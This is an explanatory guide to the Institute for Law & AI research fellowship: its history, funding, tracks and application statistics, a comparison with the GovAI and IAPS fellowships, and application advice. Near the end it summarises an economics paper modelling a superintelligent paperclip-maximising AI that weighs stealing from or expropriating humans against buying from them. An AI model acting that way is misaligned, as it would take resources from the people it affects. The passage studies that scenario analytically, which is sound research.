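# The Institute for Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship as a route into AI law and policy

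## What the fellowship is and how it has grown

The Summer Research Fellowship of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a paid, mentored programme in which law students, practising lawyers and legal academics spend ten weeks researching AI law and policy. Many questions in AI governance take legal training to answer. For example, the US government might want an existing agency to set safety rules for the most capable AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts reject agency rules of vast economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised them, and Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes before such models existed. If the doctrine blocks a safety rule, even a technically sound one, the rule is useless until Congress passes a new statute. One of the topics LawAI suggested to its 2024 fellows was how far the doctrine limits what agencies can do about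 advanced AI.

LawAI is an independent think tank based mainly in Washington, DC and Cambridge, UK. Its staff publish legal research, advise governments and legislatures, and run the fellowship and several annual workshops.

### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

The organisation grew out of a Harvard Law School group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. When the founders announced it in August 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, they dated the idea to autumn 2018 (Legal Priorities Project, 2020). *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's current account of itself, gives 2019 as the starting date. Christoph Winter led the project from the beginning, and the other founding members were Eric Martínez, Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett.

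They planned to work out which problems legal scholars should tackle first. They started from longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a moral priority today, and it led them to four areas: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) became LawAI some time between 28 November 2023 and 7 February 2024. The posts listed in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* show a staff member still linking to the old website on the first date and the organisation posting under its new name on the second. LawAI now says it made the change because its staff, after exploring problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and saw a gap in rigorous legal research on it.

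That is probably true, but the Legal Priorities Project (2023) gave a fuller and franker list of reasons in its annual report for 2022, which came out some months before the renaming. Staff had come to expect transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society) much sooner than before. ChatGPT had made lawmakers and law professors take the subject seriously. They had also become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruist causes. The collapse affected LPP's own finances too. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given LPP nearly $1.2 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. That was more than LPP spent in the whole of that year, which was about $1.1 million.

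LawAI has grown fast since then. During 2025 its core staff rose from 20 to 28 and its expenses came to $5.1 million, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Its expenses a year earlier were $2.06 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* (LawAI still files under a version of its old name). Staff costs took about 71% of the 2025 total. The other 29%, roughly $1.5 million, included events, offices and contractors as well as fellows' pay, so fellows' pay can only be put at well under that sum.

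LawAI's funders are harder to identify. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile that draws on US tax filings, attributes $5.0 million of the $5.5 million in recorded grants between 2021 and 2024 to the National Philanthropic Trust. That money may have come from several donors, because the Trust manages accounts for many donors and its filings don't disclose their names. The list of grants is also incomplete, since ProPublica reports revenue of $7.85 million for LawAI in 2024 alone. LawAI describes its donors only as a diverse group of foundations and individuals.

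### The three tracks

LawAI has three research teams, and a candidate applies to work with a particular one.

The US Law & Policy track covers regulators' powers and procedures, controlling computing hardware as a way to govern AI, and liability and insurance for harm caused by AI. Fellows normally work in Washington. They need some formal US legal study or comparable professional experience, though someone about to start the first year of law school can qualify.

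The EU Law track focuses on the European Union's 2024 AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and can perform many different tasks. Fellows normally work in Cambridge. LawAI asks for a background in law, but not in EU law, and accepts people who studied outside Europe.

Legal Frontiers is the most speculative of the three. Its fellows work on law-following AI, the proposal that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, and on automated governance, which uses AI for regulatory tasks such as checking compliance. The track is remote-first, and LawAI will consider exceptional candidates from outside law. One 2025 fellow, the economist Henry Thompson, built a simple model in which ordinary constraints such as budgets and government sanctions lead AI agents with alien goals to behave normally.

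### Round by round

The first fellowship took place in summer 2020, before the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had officially launched. LPP chose six fellows from 72 applicants (8.3%). In 2021 there were 148 applicants for 15 places (10.1%). The applicant pool also broadened, with the share who were students or graduates of the world's top 20 law schools falling from 63% to 24%. In both years applicants proposed their own topics, and most fellows spent the summer on the topic they had proposed. One 2021 fellow wrote about extreme climate change, another about using lawsuits to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe), and a third about the economic regulation of AI.

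The fellowship almost certainly did not run in 2022. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) lists a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford, a writing competition, a conference and a workshop in its review of that year, but no summer fellowship, and the programme history it published in March 2023 skips from 2021 to plans for future editions. A participant in the Summer Institute later reported having "started a fellowship at LPP", but that seems to have been an individual appointment. The Summer Institute was a separate programme, so its figures, 473 applicants for 35 places, shouldn't go into the fellowship's record.

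The fellowship returned in 2023 with AI as its subject. It was remote, lasted 8 to 12 weeks and paid $10,000 in total, or about $830 to $1,250 a week. The US track will pay $2,000 a week in 2027. The call went out late, with a deadline of 6 July, and a reader objected that students at good law schools would have made their summer plans long before. In reply, Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023) explained that the funder had agreed to pay only if the staff found suitable applicants, and that they had decided to take the chance. They had received 864 applications, 122 of them from the United States.

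The number of fellows LPP took that year can only be estimated. At the start of 2023, it planned to take five to ten. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $75,000 grant to LPP for a fellowship with the same name as the 2023 programme, enough to cover seven stipends with a little left over. If LPP kept to its plan, it accepted between 0.6% and 1.2% of applications, a small fraction of the rate two years before.

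In 2024 the programme kept its pay and remote format and ran under the LawAI name, with a February deadline that suited law students better. Applications still fell by about a quarter, to 638, and it's unclear why.

The fellowship then grew sharply. For summer 2025, LawAI issued a separate call for each track, addressed to "law students, professionals, and academics", whereas the 2024 announcement had been aimed at law students and postdocs. It received 4,971 applications. That autumn it also took applications for a first winter round, which began in early 2026. The summer 2026 round had a fixed length of ten weeks, and LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* advertised pay of between $1,500 and $2,400 a week.

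| Round | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 72 | 6 | 8.3% |
| Summer 2021 | 148 | 15 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | no round | – | – |
| Summer 2023 | 864 | 5–10 planned | 0.6–1.2% if the plan held |
| Summer 2024 | 638 | no total found | – |
| Summer 2025 | 4,971 | no total found | – |
| Winter 2026 | about 1,118, by subtraction | no total found | – |
| Summer 2026 | no total found | no total found | – |

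In its report for 2025, LawAI calls the fellowship "highly-selective" but does not say how many applicants became fellows. The label is still hard to dispute, because even a cohort of 50, more than three times the largest on record, would have meant accepting only 1% of applications.

### What the growth figures mean

LawAI gives two figures for growth in applications in 2025 that are hard to reconcile. It received 6,089 applications to its summer and winter fellowships combined, which it correctly describes as 9.5 times the 638 of 2024. It describes the 4,971 applications to the summer fellowship alone as a "6.8x increase over the previous year", but 4,971 is 7.8 times 638.

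The second figure most likely measures the increase over the original number, since 638 plus 6.8 times 638 is almost exactly 4,971. This is an inference, because LawAI doesn't show its working. But if 4,971 were 6.8 times the previous summer's total, that total would have been about 731, which is more than the 638 that LawAI reports for all its seasonal fellowships in 2024. So the two figures use different conventions. As multiples of the 2024 totals, they are 9.5 times for the seasonal fellowships and 7.8 times for summer. The summer figure is the fairer comparison because there was no winter round in 2024.

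Even 7.8 somewhat overstates the growth in interest. The 2024 total was low, and compared with the 864 applications of 2023, the growth is a bit less than sixfold. LawAI also counts applications, not people, and it tells candidates that they may apply to several tracks but must submit a separate application for each. If that rule already held in 2025 and every candidate had applied to all three tracks, which is surely far from what happened, the 4,971 applications would have come from 1,657 people, still about 2.6 times the whole 2024 total. The true number of applicants is somewhere between 1,657 and 4,971. Someone who applies to several tracks has a better chance of getting in than any one of their applications does.

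None of this shows how strong the competition is, because a short online form open to applicants from every country will attract many people with little chance of a place. The US track in particular excludes most people without American legal experience.

### From existential risk to the rule of law

The wording of the calls has also changed. In 2023 fellows were to work on "how the law can help to mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". The Legal Priorities Project invited people considering using their careers to reduce such risks, and asked on the application form how familiar they were with the debate. By February 2024 "existential risks from artificial intelligence" had softened to "risks from transformative artificial intelligence". LawAI now describes its mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law", and none of its three calls for summer 2027 contains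 the words "existential risk".

Some of this change is substantive. LPP announced in its 2022 report that it would start no more major projects on general legal protection for future generations, and fellows no longer work on climate change or biological risk. The AI research, though, has changed much less than the language around it. The 2023 topics included liability for harm from AI, the powers of US agencies, and the major questions doctrine, all of which would fit the US team's work today. The EU team concentrates on what the AI Act calls systemic risks from the most advanced models. In the 2025 report, Winter, still the director, writes that the legal decisions of the coming years will plausibly shape humanity's trajectory for decades.

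Concern about catastrophe seems to have remained in the choice of subjects but disappeared from the invitation to apply. At least part of this change was probably deliberate, given that the Legal Priorities Project wrote in 2023 about policymakers' wariness of longtermism and about adjusting its arguments and tone to avoid polarising people. The 2023 invitation required applicants to be willing to engage with existential risks from AI, whereas a lawyer who wants to work on enforcing the AI Act and has never thought much about human extinction can now apply without pretending otherwise.

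## Choosing between the LawAI, GovAI and IAPS fellowships

Lawyers who want to move into AI policy can also apply to two fellowships that take people from many professions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, runs three-month programmes in London and Washington, twice a year in each city. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank focused on AI, national security and geopolitics, plans to take up to 45 people for three months in spring 2027, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. As of early December 2026, only LawAI is still accepting applications for its next round, so the comparison matters most to people who have already applied to GovAI or are planning a year ahead.

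| | LawAI | GovAI | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next round | US and Legal Frontiers: 14 June–20 August 2027; EU: 28 June–3 September 2027 | 7 June–27 August 2027 | 22 February–14 May 2027 |
| Deadline | 29 January 2027 | 22 November 2026 (closed) | Closed |
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Place | US: Washington; EU: Cambridge; Legal Frontiers: remote-first | London or Washington, in person | Two weeks in Washington, then Washington, London or remote |
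| Pay for a full stay | US: $20,000, or $30,000 with relocation; EU: £10,000, or £17,000 with relocation; Legal Frontiers: $18,000 in the US, £10,000 in the UK or EU | Washington: $21,000; London: £12,000 (rates from earlier rounds) | Fellows: $18,000; senior fellows: $24,000; $3,000 more in Washington or London |
| Cohort size | Not stated | About 20 in Washington; London not stated | Up to 45 |
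| Background sought | Legal training; Legal Frontiers also considers exceptional non-lawyers | Open; graduate study, research or policy experience helps | Open; policy, technical, academic or government experience helps |
| Kind of work | Legal research and advice | Independent research; in London, also non-research projects | Policy research or applied policy work |
| Supervision | Mentor from the staff or affiliates | Supervisor, seen weekly, and a research manager | Mentor and coach, each seen weekly |
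| Selection | Form, asynchronous interview, live interview | Written application, reasoning test, paid work test, interview | Application, written task and recorded interview, live interview |
| Visa support | Helps where it can; pays UK visa costs on the EU track | None for Washington; three-month work visas for London | No US or UK work visas |

### What the pay comes to

LawAI pays people who have to move more than GovAI or IAPS does. A fellow who relocates to Washington for the US track gets $2,000 a week for ten weeks, plus $10,000 for relocation and housing, for a total of $30,000, or $3,000 a week. The stipend in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is $21,000 for twelve weeks, or $1,750 a week, plus help with travel. An ordinary IAPS fellow in Washington also gets $21,000, made up of $18,000 and a $3,000 supplement. Senior IAPS fellows there get $27,000, or $2,250 a week. Without the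 supplement, the IAPS rates are $1,500 and $2,000 a week.

The ranking changes for someone who already lives in Washington. LawAI gives relocation money only to fellows who relocate, so a local would earn $20,000 there and $21,000 at GovAI, though GovAI requires two more weeks of work.

The relocation money is also worth less than it looks because LawAI treats it as taxable income. A fellow who pays 25% tax on it, for example, has $7,500 left for ten weeks of housing. But LawAI doesn't ask for receipts, so a fellow who finds a cheap room keeps the difference. GovAI and IAPS don't mention tax on their stipends, but those may still be taxable.

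In the UK, LawAI and GovAI both pay a basic rate of £1,000 a week. LawAI pays another £7,000, again taxable, to EU-track fellows who move to Cambridge for the full ten weeks, which raises their rate to £1,700 a week. GovAI paid its London fellows £12,000 for twelve weeks in 2026, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, with travel support and weekday lunches but no housing payment. IAPS pays fellows in London $1,750 a week, which is more than GovAI's £1,000 as long as a pound is worth less than $1.75.

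Legal Frontiers has no standard relocation payment. LawAI pays its fellows $1,800 a week in the US and £1,000 a week in the UK or EU, and may pay extra to those who work from one of its offices. It doesn't list a rate for fellows who live elsewhere, so a lawyer in Nairobi or Delhi would need to ask before accepting.

GovAI's list of openings doesn't give a stipend for summer 2027. A reasonable guess for Washington is $21,000, the figure in both GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and its winter 2027 call. If that is wrong, it is probably too low, because GovAI has raised its pay before. It paid $18,000 in Washington a round earlier, according to *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, and £11,000 in London, according to *Summer Fellowship 2025*. IAPS has also raised its rates, from the $15,000 and $22,000 it offered for summer 2026 in an advert carried by Rutgers University.

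### Legal analysis or general policy work

The fellowships differ more in their work than in their pay. LawAI generally requires legal training, and its fellows spend the summer researching legal questions, either for their own article or for a staff project. GovAI and IAPS cover AI policy as a whole. For example, if the US government wanted advanced chips to report their location after export, a LawAI fellow might study whether current export-control law lets the Commerce Department require this. IAPS lists chip export controls and verification technology among its main fields, so an IAPS fellow might study whether the tracking would work and how smugglers would get round it.

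Neither general programme is looking specifically for lawyers. GovAI's list of useful backgrounds for Washington includes political science, engineering, biosecurity and China studies. It doesn't include law, but GovAI stresses that the list is incomplete. IAPS looks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, and counts policy or government experience as a strong plus. In its summer 2026 advert, IAPS did list law among the backgrounds it wanted.

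A lawyer with their own research question will probably have the most freedom at GovAI, where fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor's advice. IAPS usually has fellows join work their supervisor is already doing and accepts only a few independent proposals per cohort. That is a drawback for someone with a thesis to write, but it may well be an advantage for someone who doesn't yet know which questions matter. At LawAI, fellows and mentors choose the topic together, within the team's research priorities.

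GovAI and IAPS also have tracks for people who don't want to do research. GovAI's Applied Track, which runs only in London, puts fellows on projects that GovAI or its partners propose, in areas such as communications, events, operations and fundraising. One past partner is the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. GovAI recommends its Research Track for people who want to do policy research or explain it to policymakers. The applied track at IAPS is closer to policymaking. Its past fellows have run policy workshops, helped assess grant applications and worked on policy memos.

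Some projects at IAPS are close to legal work. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, including Yvette Bourcicot, a Georgetown law graduate and former senior US Army official. She worked with The Future Society, another AI policy organisation, to support the implementation of state AI safety laws.

IAPS offers closer routine supervision than GovAI. Its fellows meet their mentor every week and have a separate weekly session with a coach on career plans and project management. GovAI's fellows also see their supervisor weekly, and in Washington each research manager looks after about ten of the twenty or so fellows.

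The fellowships also select candidates differently. GovAI gives candidates who pass its first screen an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who do well take a paid work test, and the last stage is an interview, with reference checks for Washington. IAPS sets a written task and a short recorded interview before a live one. LawAI relies on a short form and two interviews. GovAI and IAPS therefore give candidates whose CVs don't reflect their ability more chance to demonstrate it, provided they get past the initial application.

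### The 2027 calendar

Nobody can do both the GovAI and LawAI fellowships in summer 2027, because their dates overlap and both expect full-time work. LawAI's US and Legal Frontiers tracks fall within GovAI's dates, and the EU track overlaps with GovAI for nine of its ten weeks.

A candidate who met GovAI's 22 November deadline, which appeared in an earlier version of its list of openings, can still apply to LawAI by 29 January and choose later. The two may reply at around the same time, since GovAI planned to tell its London candidates in March last time, and LawAI aims for mid-March on the US track and the end of March on the other two. Both ask candidates who need an answer by a certain date to tell them. LawAI's EU team considers applications as they arrive, which is some reason to apply early.

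A fellow can do both IAPS's spring round and LawAI's summer one, because the IAPS round ends on 14 May, a month before LawAI's first tracks start. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay by four to twelve weeks. A four-week extension would end on Friday 11 June, and LawAI's US track begins the following Monday, so a longer extension would overlap with it.

Choosing one programme for 2027 doesn't rule out another later. Jonathan Iwry, a Harvard law graduate on the 2026 IAPS roster, had already been a summer fellow at LawAI, and Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on the same roster, had been a winter fellow at GovAI.

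The next openings after January are harder to predict. GovAI closed applications for its winter 2027 fellowship in Washington on 12 July 2026, so applications for the following winter may well close in July 2027. IAPS ran its 2026 fellowship from June to August, with a deadline of 2 February. It hasn't announced a summer round in its spring 2027 call, but if it runs one on the 2026 timetable, applications would close days after LawAI's.

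### For a law student

LawAI is the best first choice for a student who wants to stay in law. It pays the most to people who move, and a student can spend the summer on a law review article with a mentor who knows the subject. Students applying to the US track should plan to be in Washington, because LawAI considers whether applicants can attend in person when it selects fellows.

GovAI makes more sense for a student who suspects they would rather work in policy than practise law. It has no degree requirement, and in Washington it welcomes promising undergraduates. It finishes later, on 27 August, and so may overlap with the start of term at US law schools, as may the EU track, which ends on 3 September. Final-year students sitting a US bar exam in late July would struggle to combine it with any of these summer programmes.

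The spring round at IAPS clashes with the teaching term, and IAPS offers only a few part-time places, for exceptional candidates. A summer round would be a real option, however. Michael Endrias joined the 2026 cohort while still a law student at Howard University, alongside several undergraduates in other subjects. He is the only current law student in the 28 biographies, and only two other biographies mention a US law degree. Law students can evidently get into a general programme, but it is unclear from the roster how hard this is for them, because IAPS doesn't say how many applied. The reasons to choose IAPS are the close coaching and the chance to try policy work outside research.

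### For a practising lawyer

The case for LawAI is strongest for a lawyer who wants to keep using their legal skills. It doesn't require earlier work on AI, and a ten-week fellowship requires less leave than a twelve-week one. The US track pays $2,000 a week, equivalent to $104,000 a year. That would be a pay cut for most lawyers at large US firms, although LawAI may pay more to people with exceptional experience. The fellowship requires full-time work, which will rule out anyone who can't get leave.

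GovAI is more flexible for some professionals already in Washington. Government staffers, think-tank researchers and others whose work relates to AI governance may be able to do its fellowship part-time at reduced pay. In London, GovAI has sometimes adjusted the terms for exceptional senior candidates. Another option for lawyers in US government or at think tanks who can't take any leave is GovAI's US AI Policy Program, a free evening course of about five hours a week that ran in autumn 2026.

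IAPS is the best fit for an experienced lawyer who wants to move out of legal analysis. Ten of the 28 fellows on its 2026 roster were senior fellows, so mid-career people are a large part of the programme. Its applied track is meant for people who want to turn existing professional skills into policy experience. Senior fellows earn $24,000, and they can work from home after the first two weeks, so they don't have to rent a second home.

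### For a lawyer without US or UK work rights

LawAI's EU track has the best terms for a lawyer in this position. LawAI will try to arrange sponsorship through a partner organisation, and it pays the visa application fee and the Immigration Health Surcharge, which the UK charges many visa applicants for access to its health service. If the visa application fails, LawAI will arrange remote participation, though the fellow would presumably lose the £7,000 that is tied to living in Cambridge.

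GovAI's London programme is the other realistic way to work in person. In its summer 2026 call, GovAI said it could sponsor three-month work visas, but warned that successful applicants would have to spend part of the process in the country where they applied. It did not promise a remote place to anyone who couldn't get a visa. Its Washington programme is closed to anyone without the right to work in the US.

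IAPS fellows can work remotely from many countries without a work visa, but all of them must attend the opening two weeks in Washington. IAPS provides an invitation letter, but fellows have to obtain the visa for the trip themselves. Legal Frontiers carries a similar visa risk, since its fellows can work from home but must attend a week in Washington. It also normally requires deep knowledge of US, EU or UK law.

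The US track is the weakest of LawAI's three for this candidate. LawAI promises to make every reasonable effort to help with visas, but it doesn't guarantee a remote place if those efforts fail. The track also requires a US legal background, which rules out many foreign lawyers. The main exception is a foreign student already at a US law school, who may be able to get temporary work permission through their student visa. They should check with the school before applying.

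## Getting in and using the ten weeks

### Choosing a track

Most candidates can tell from their legal training which track suits them, but some could apply to more than one. For example, a German lawyer could apply to the US track on the basis of an American LLM (a master's degree in law). She could also apply to the EU track, where experience of EU law would help and where LawAI currently studies how German AI governance interacts with the EU's. If she has an original idea about how the law should treat AI agents, she could apply to Legal Frontiers too.

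Each track has a separate application, and all three would take her a little over an hour in total. Applying to more than one track is only worthwhile if she has something to propose to each team.

Legal Frontiers is the only realistic track for someone with no legal training. According to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*, the organisation generally doesn't consider such people for the other two tracks, although experience of legal research can replace a law degree on the EU track. LawAI encourages applications to Legal Frontiers from people in fields including computer science, economics, history and psychology. These applicants must be able to explain how their research could improve law and policy for advanced AI, and LawAI still expects most successful applicants to have a strong legal background.

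LawAI also tells anyone who wants to do technical research to find their own qualified technical supervisor. For example, a computer scientist who wants to test whether AI agents obey contract law should start looking for one before applying.

Students taking law as an undergraduate degree, as is normal outside the US, have a chance of getting onto the EU and Legal Frontiers tracks in their final year. All three tracks require full professional fluency in English.

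### The form and the interviews

Applicants to every track submit a form, complete an asynchronous interview (one without a live interviewer), and then speak with a member of the research staff.

The form takes about 20 minutes, or up to 30 on the EU track. LawAI doesn't publish the questions in its calls, but the 2023 form is a reasonable guide. Applicants that year submitted a CV and four answers of at most 750 characters (roughly 120 words) each, covering existential risk, their motivation, preferred topics and career plans. Writing samples were optional. A form this short can't test legal reasoning, so LawAI probably uses it mainly to check eligibility, compare CVs and find people with a specific reason to apply.

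The asynchronous interview lasts about 20 minutes on the US and Legal Frontiers tracks. LawAI uses it to learn how a candidate sees the development of AI and its implications for society, law and policy. The EU version takes 30 minutes and also covers motivation and past research. The interview seems designed to distinguish candidates who have thought about where the technology is going from good lawyers who haven't. A candidate who expects AI agents to be making contracts unsupervised within a few years, and can say which legal rules would then stop working, will have much more to talk about than one who has only a general sense that AI raises many challenges.

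LawAI probably adopted the asynchronous format because it receives so many applications. In its call for 2025, LawAI described a first interview of about 30 minutes and didn't call it asynchronous. Live half-hour interviews for even a tenth of that summer's 4,971 applications would have taken about 250 hours of staff time. The drawback for candidates is that they can't ask what a question means or respond to an interviewer's doubts.

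They can do both in the last interview, which takes 45 minutes on the US track, 30 on the EU track and 30 to 45 on Legal Frontiers. It covers the candidate's research interests, goals and fit with the programme, and is the closest LawAI comes to testing research ability. In 2023 LawAI wanted people who could direct their own research with limited supervision, write clearly and think critically. An interviewer can learn something about a candidate's independence and critical thinking by asking them to defend a topic, so candidates should arrive with a question, a reason why it matters and a realistic idea of what they could finish over the summer. They should also ask who would mentor them, because LawAI doesn't name the mentors in its calls for applications.

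Decisions follow in March. LawAI gives no individual feedback, so anyone who wants comments on a research idea should get them from a professor or colleague before applying.

LawAI says it may use AI tools to help review EU track applications at any stage, but that a member of its team makes every decision. It doesn't say what the tools do. If they summarise or rank applications, they could still influence those decisions. LawAI's calls for the other two tracks include no such statement, but it may use AI to review those applications too.

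LawAI also pays $1,000 to eligible people who refer a successful candidate to any of the tracks, so a friend who recommends the fellowship may have a small financial interest in the candidate getting in.

### Timing for US law students

The late call for applications was once a serious problem for US law students. A reader complained about it in the comments on Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023). The reader suspected that LPP was losing applicants as a result, possibly including some of the best, and that a writing competition the summer before had the same problem.

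LPP agreed about the calendar but gave three reasons for going ahead: the funder had promised to pay only if suitable people applied, people outside US law schools could apply, and a successful round would make it easier to get funding earlier for the next one.

The reply has held up fairly well. Only 14% of the 2023 applications came from the United States, which is consistent with the criticism, although LPP gave no figure from a better-timed round for comparison. The deadline did move, to 16 February in 2024 and 24 January in 2025, and for summer 2027 it is 29 January.

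Law firms have shifted their hiring earlier even more quickly. Large US firms hire students as summer associates, mainly for the summer after the second year of law school, and many firms later offer them permanent jobs. According to NALP, an association that tracks US legal recruitment, law offices made 45% of their summer offers before August in 2023 and 78% in 2024. For summer 2026, they made 85% of offers before July 2025 (NALP, 2026). The next cycle was probably at least as early. NALP's *2026 Survey of Legal Employers on Summer Program Recruiting* (2026) asks for summer 2027 results as of 1 August 2026 and invites firms that have already finished to reply sooner.

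A second-year student who will spend summer 2027 at a large firm therefore most likely got the offer in the first half of 2026, well before LawAI's deadline. The 2023 criticism still applies to these students. LawAI could only fix this by choosing fellows about a year before they start, which would be a poor way to staff research on a subject that changes every few months.

First-year students can fit the fellowship in more easily, but firms have started to compete for them in January too. Flo Recruit's *Law Student Recruiting Mid-Season Insights* (2026), which uses data from the company's recruiting software, reports an unprecedented volume of offers in January 2026. Of these, 43% included the summer after first year and 83% the summer after second year, so some must have covered both. According to LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test, some firms now begin recruiting in the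 first semester of law school. A first-year who gets an offer from a firm in January may have to answer it before LawAI decides in mid-March, so it would help to put the firm's deadline on the form.

A first-year law student who spends summer 2027 at LawAI can still work at a firm in summer 2028, though much of the recruiting for that job will probably happen before the fellowship starts in June. This timing is less of a concern for students heading for government, public-interest work or academia, since these figures describe law firm hiring.

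The fellowship has become less flexible. In 2025, US fellows could start in late May or mid-June, stay for 8 to 12 weeks, and finish part-time if classes resumed. The 2027 fellowship has one start date, which LawAI will adjust only in exceptional circumstances. That makes it much harder to split a summer between LawAI and a firm.

### Agreeing on a project

Fellows and their mentors can agree on one long piece, such as a report or a law review article, or on legal research for several staff projects. Some fellows may also help advise policymakers.

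US fellows have considerable discretion over format, more than fellows on the other tracks, and can choose whether a topic becomes a law review article or a policy brief, for example. On the EU track, fellows can join an existing project or develop their own, but the team's priorities and the fellow's expertise determine both the topic and the kind of output. Legal Frontiers assigns the mentor and asks applicants to note on the application form any strong preference for one type of project.

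Fellows can mix the two kinds of work. According to LawAI's *Kevin Frazier*, Frazier used his fellowship to develop the first open-source syllabus on law and AI, with recorded lectures from law schools and research institutions. He also helped LawAI draft legislation and comments on proposed regulations. One 2025 fellow on the EU track said the review process for "the commentary" had improved their reasoning and writing. The commentary was almost certainly the reference work on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that LawAI began publishing with the University of Cambridge in early 2026.

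A long piece gives a fellow something to show under their own name. Work on staff projects is more likely to reach a policymaker quickly, but may leave the fellow with nothing public to show. Asked by a reader in 2024 whether it would release a collection of fellows' work, LawAI replied that some of it might be internal write-ups or private pieces for particular people or organisations. A fellow who needs a writing sample for a clerkship or an academic job would do well to agree with their mentor in the first week on a piece they can show.

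In 2020 and 2021, most fellows brought their own topics. The Legal Priorities Project then announced that future fellows would choose from a list it drew up with partner organisations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the research. That makes sense, because a student can't easily know which legal question an agency or legislature will need answered next. The 2023 list ranged from strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to the design of an international body for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN. LawAI has since loosened the system, and now publishes research directions and welcomes other topics clearly connected to them.

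A list excludes research that the staff would never have thought to ask for. Colin Bradley, a 2021 fellow, turned two fellowship projects into articles in the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, two of the most prestigious law reviews in the US. One was about *Janus*, a Supreme Court ruling on union fees, and the other was about whether states must count people who can't vote when they draw electoral districts. These are the most impressive academic publications that can be traced to the fellowship, but neither subject would fit any of today's tracks. A funder who wants usable advice on AI will find this limit reasonable, but a young scholar with an unusual idea might object to it.

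Besides working on their own projects, fellows attend regular team meetings, give occasional presentations and comment on the work of other fellows and staff. The Convening Week is the second week on every track in 2027. In 2025 the in-person week for US fellows was the fourth or seventh, depending on when they started. The earlier date is an improvement, because fellows will meet the people best placed to criticise their research question while they can still change it. Speakers in 2025 included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was then running a Georgetown think tank, and Max Katz, a policy adviser in the US Senate.

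### From question to output

José Villalobos changed topics during his 2021 fellowship, according to LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos*. He started by studying the limits of collective decision-making about existential risks, then moved to impact litigation, which means bringing court cases to achieve a lasting change in policy or public attitudes. He wrote a report on whether it could reduce existential risk, and after the fellowship he joined the staff and continued the work.

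The report then informed a narrower project at the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), on lawsuits to reduce biological risks. In *Interview subjects for impact litigation project*, LPP sought people to interview about biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Its evidence that the approach could work came from climate change, where the number of cases worldwide had doubled in six years and 58% of those outside the US had gone in favour of climate goals. This is only modest support, because climate plaintiffs can often point to damage that has already happened, whereas someone suing over a future engineered pandemic would have to persuade a court to act on a risk. Still, the ten weeks produced a question that an organisation thought worth staff time, which is a realistic aim for a summer.

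The economist Henry Thompson began with much more experience. He was already an assistant professor, according to LawAI's *Henry Thompson*, and he applied a method he knew well to the question of whether an AI system with bad goals has to behave badly.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI.

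Suppose the theft would cost people 100 and enforcement would cost them 40. They would enforce, and the AI can predict this. Punishment is worse for the AI than paying the market price, so it buys the zinc. If enforcement cost 150 instead, people would put up with the theft and the AI would steal. The AI has the same goals in both cases, but its behaviour depends on whether the threat of punishment is credible.

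Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and that people have nowhere to flee. The AI could take everything at once, but people would then have less reason to produce. Suppose taking everything brings it 100 this year and 20 in each later year, while taking a moderate share brings it 60 every year. With the moderate share, the AI gives up 40 this year and gains 40 in every later year. It will choose the moderate share if it values income a year away at least half as much as income today. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be at least that patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

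The argument is weakest where it assumes that the AI needs what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better at mining would leave the work to humans, because it would have more valuable uses for its computing power. This is much less convincing if the AI can build mining machines using few resources, or if it wants the land that people live on. He also suggests that if an AI had no interest in people's output, they could pay it to limit the harm it does, but they would need to have something it wanted.

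The paper is probably connected with the fellowship, but the connection isn't documented. Its basic case closely matches LawAI's description of Thompson's summer project, and he thanks Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's director of research, for comments. But he doesn't mention the fellowship, and he credits a different institute with supporting the work. The current version is dated June 2026, the summer after his fellowship. The basic case is a good model for a fellowship project because a reader can follow it in a few minutes and the rest of the paper builds on it.

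### What can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose a topic that is too large. Many of the topics LawAI has suggested are whole fields, such as one from 2024 on how the First Amendment, which protects free speech, will affect the leading proposals for governing AI. A fellow with ten weeks might ask whether a state law requiring developers to publish their safety test results would unconstitutionally force them to speak. The US-track fellow in LawAI's *Thomas Dorsey* has a topic of about the right size: how partial liability affects the incentives of AI firms. EU fellows who need more time may be able to stay for up to five more weeks, but LawAI doesn't guarantee mentoring for that period.

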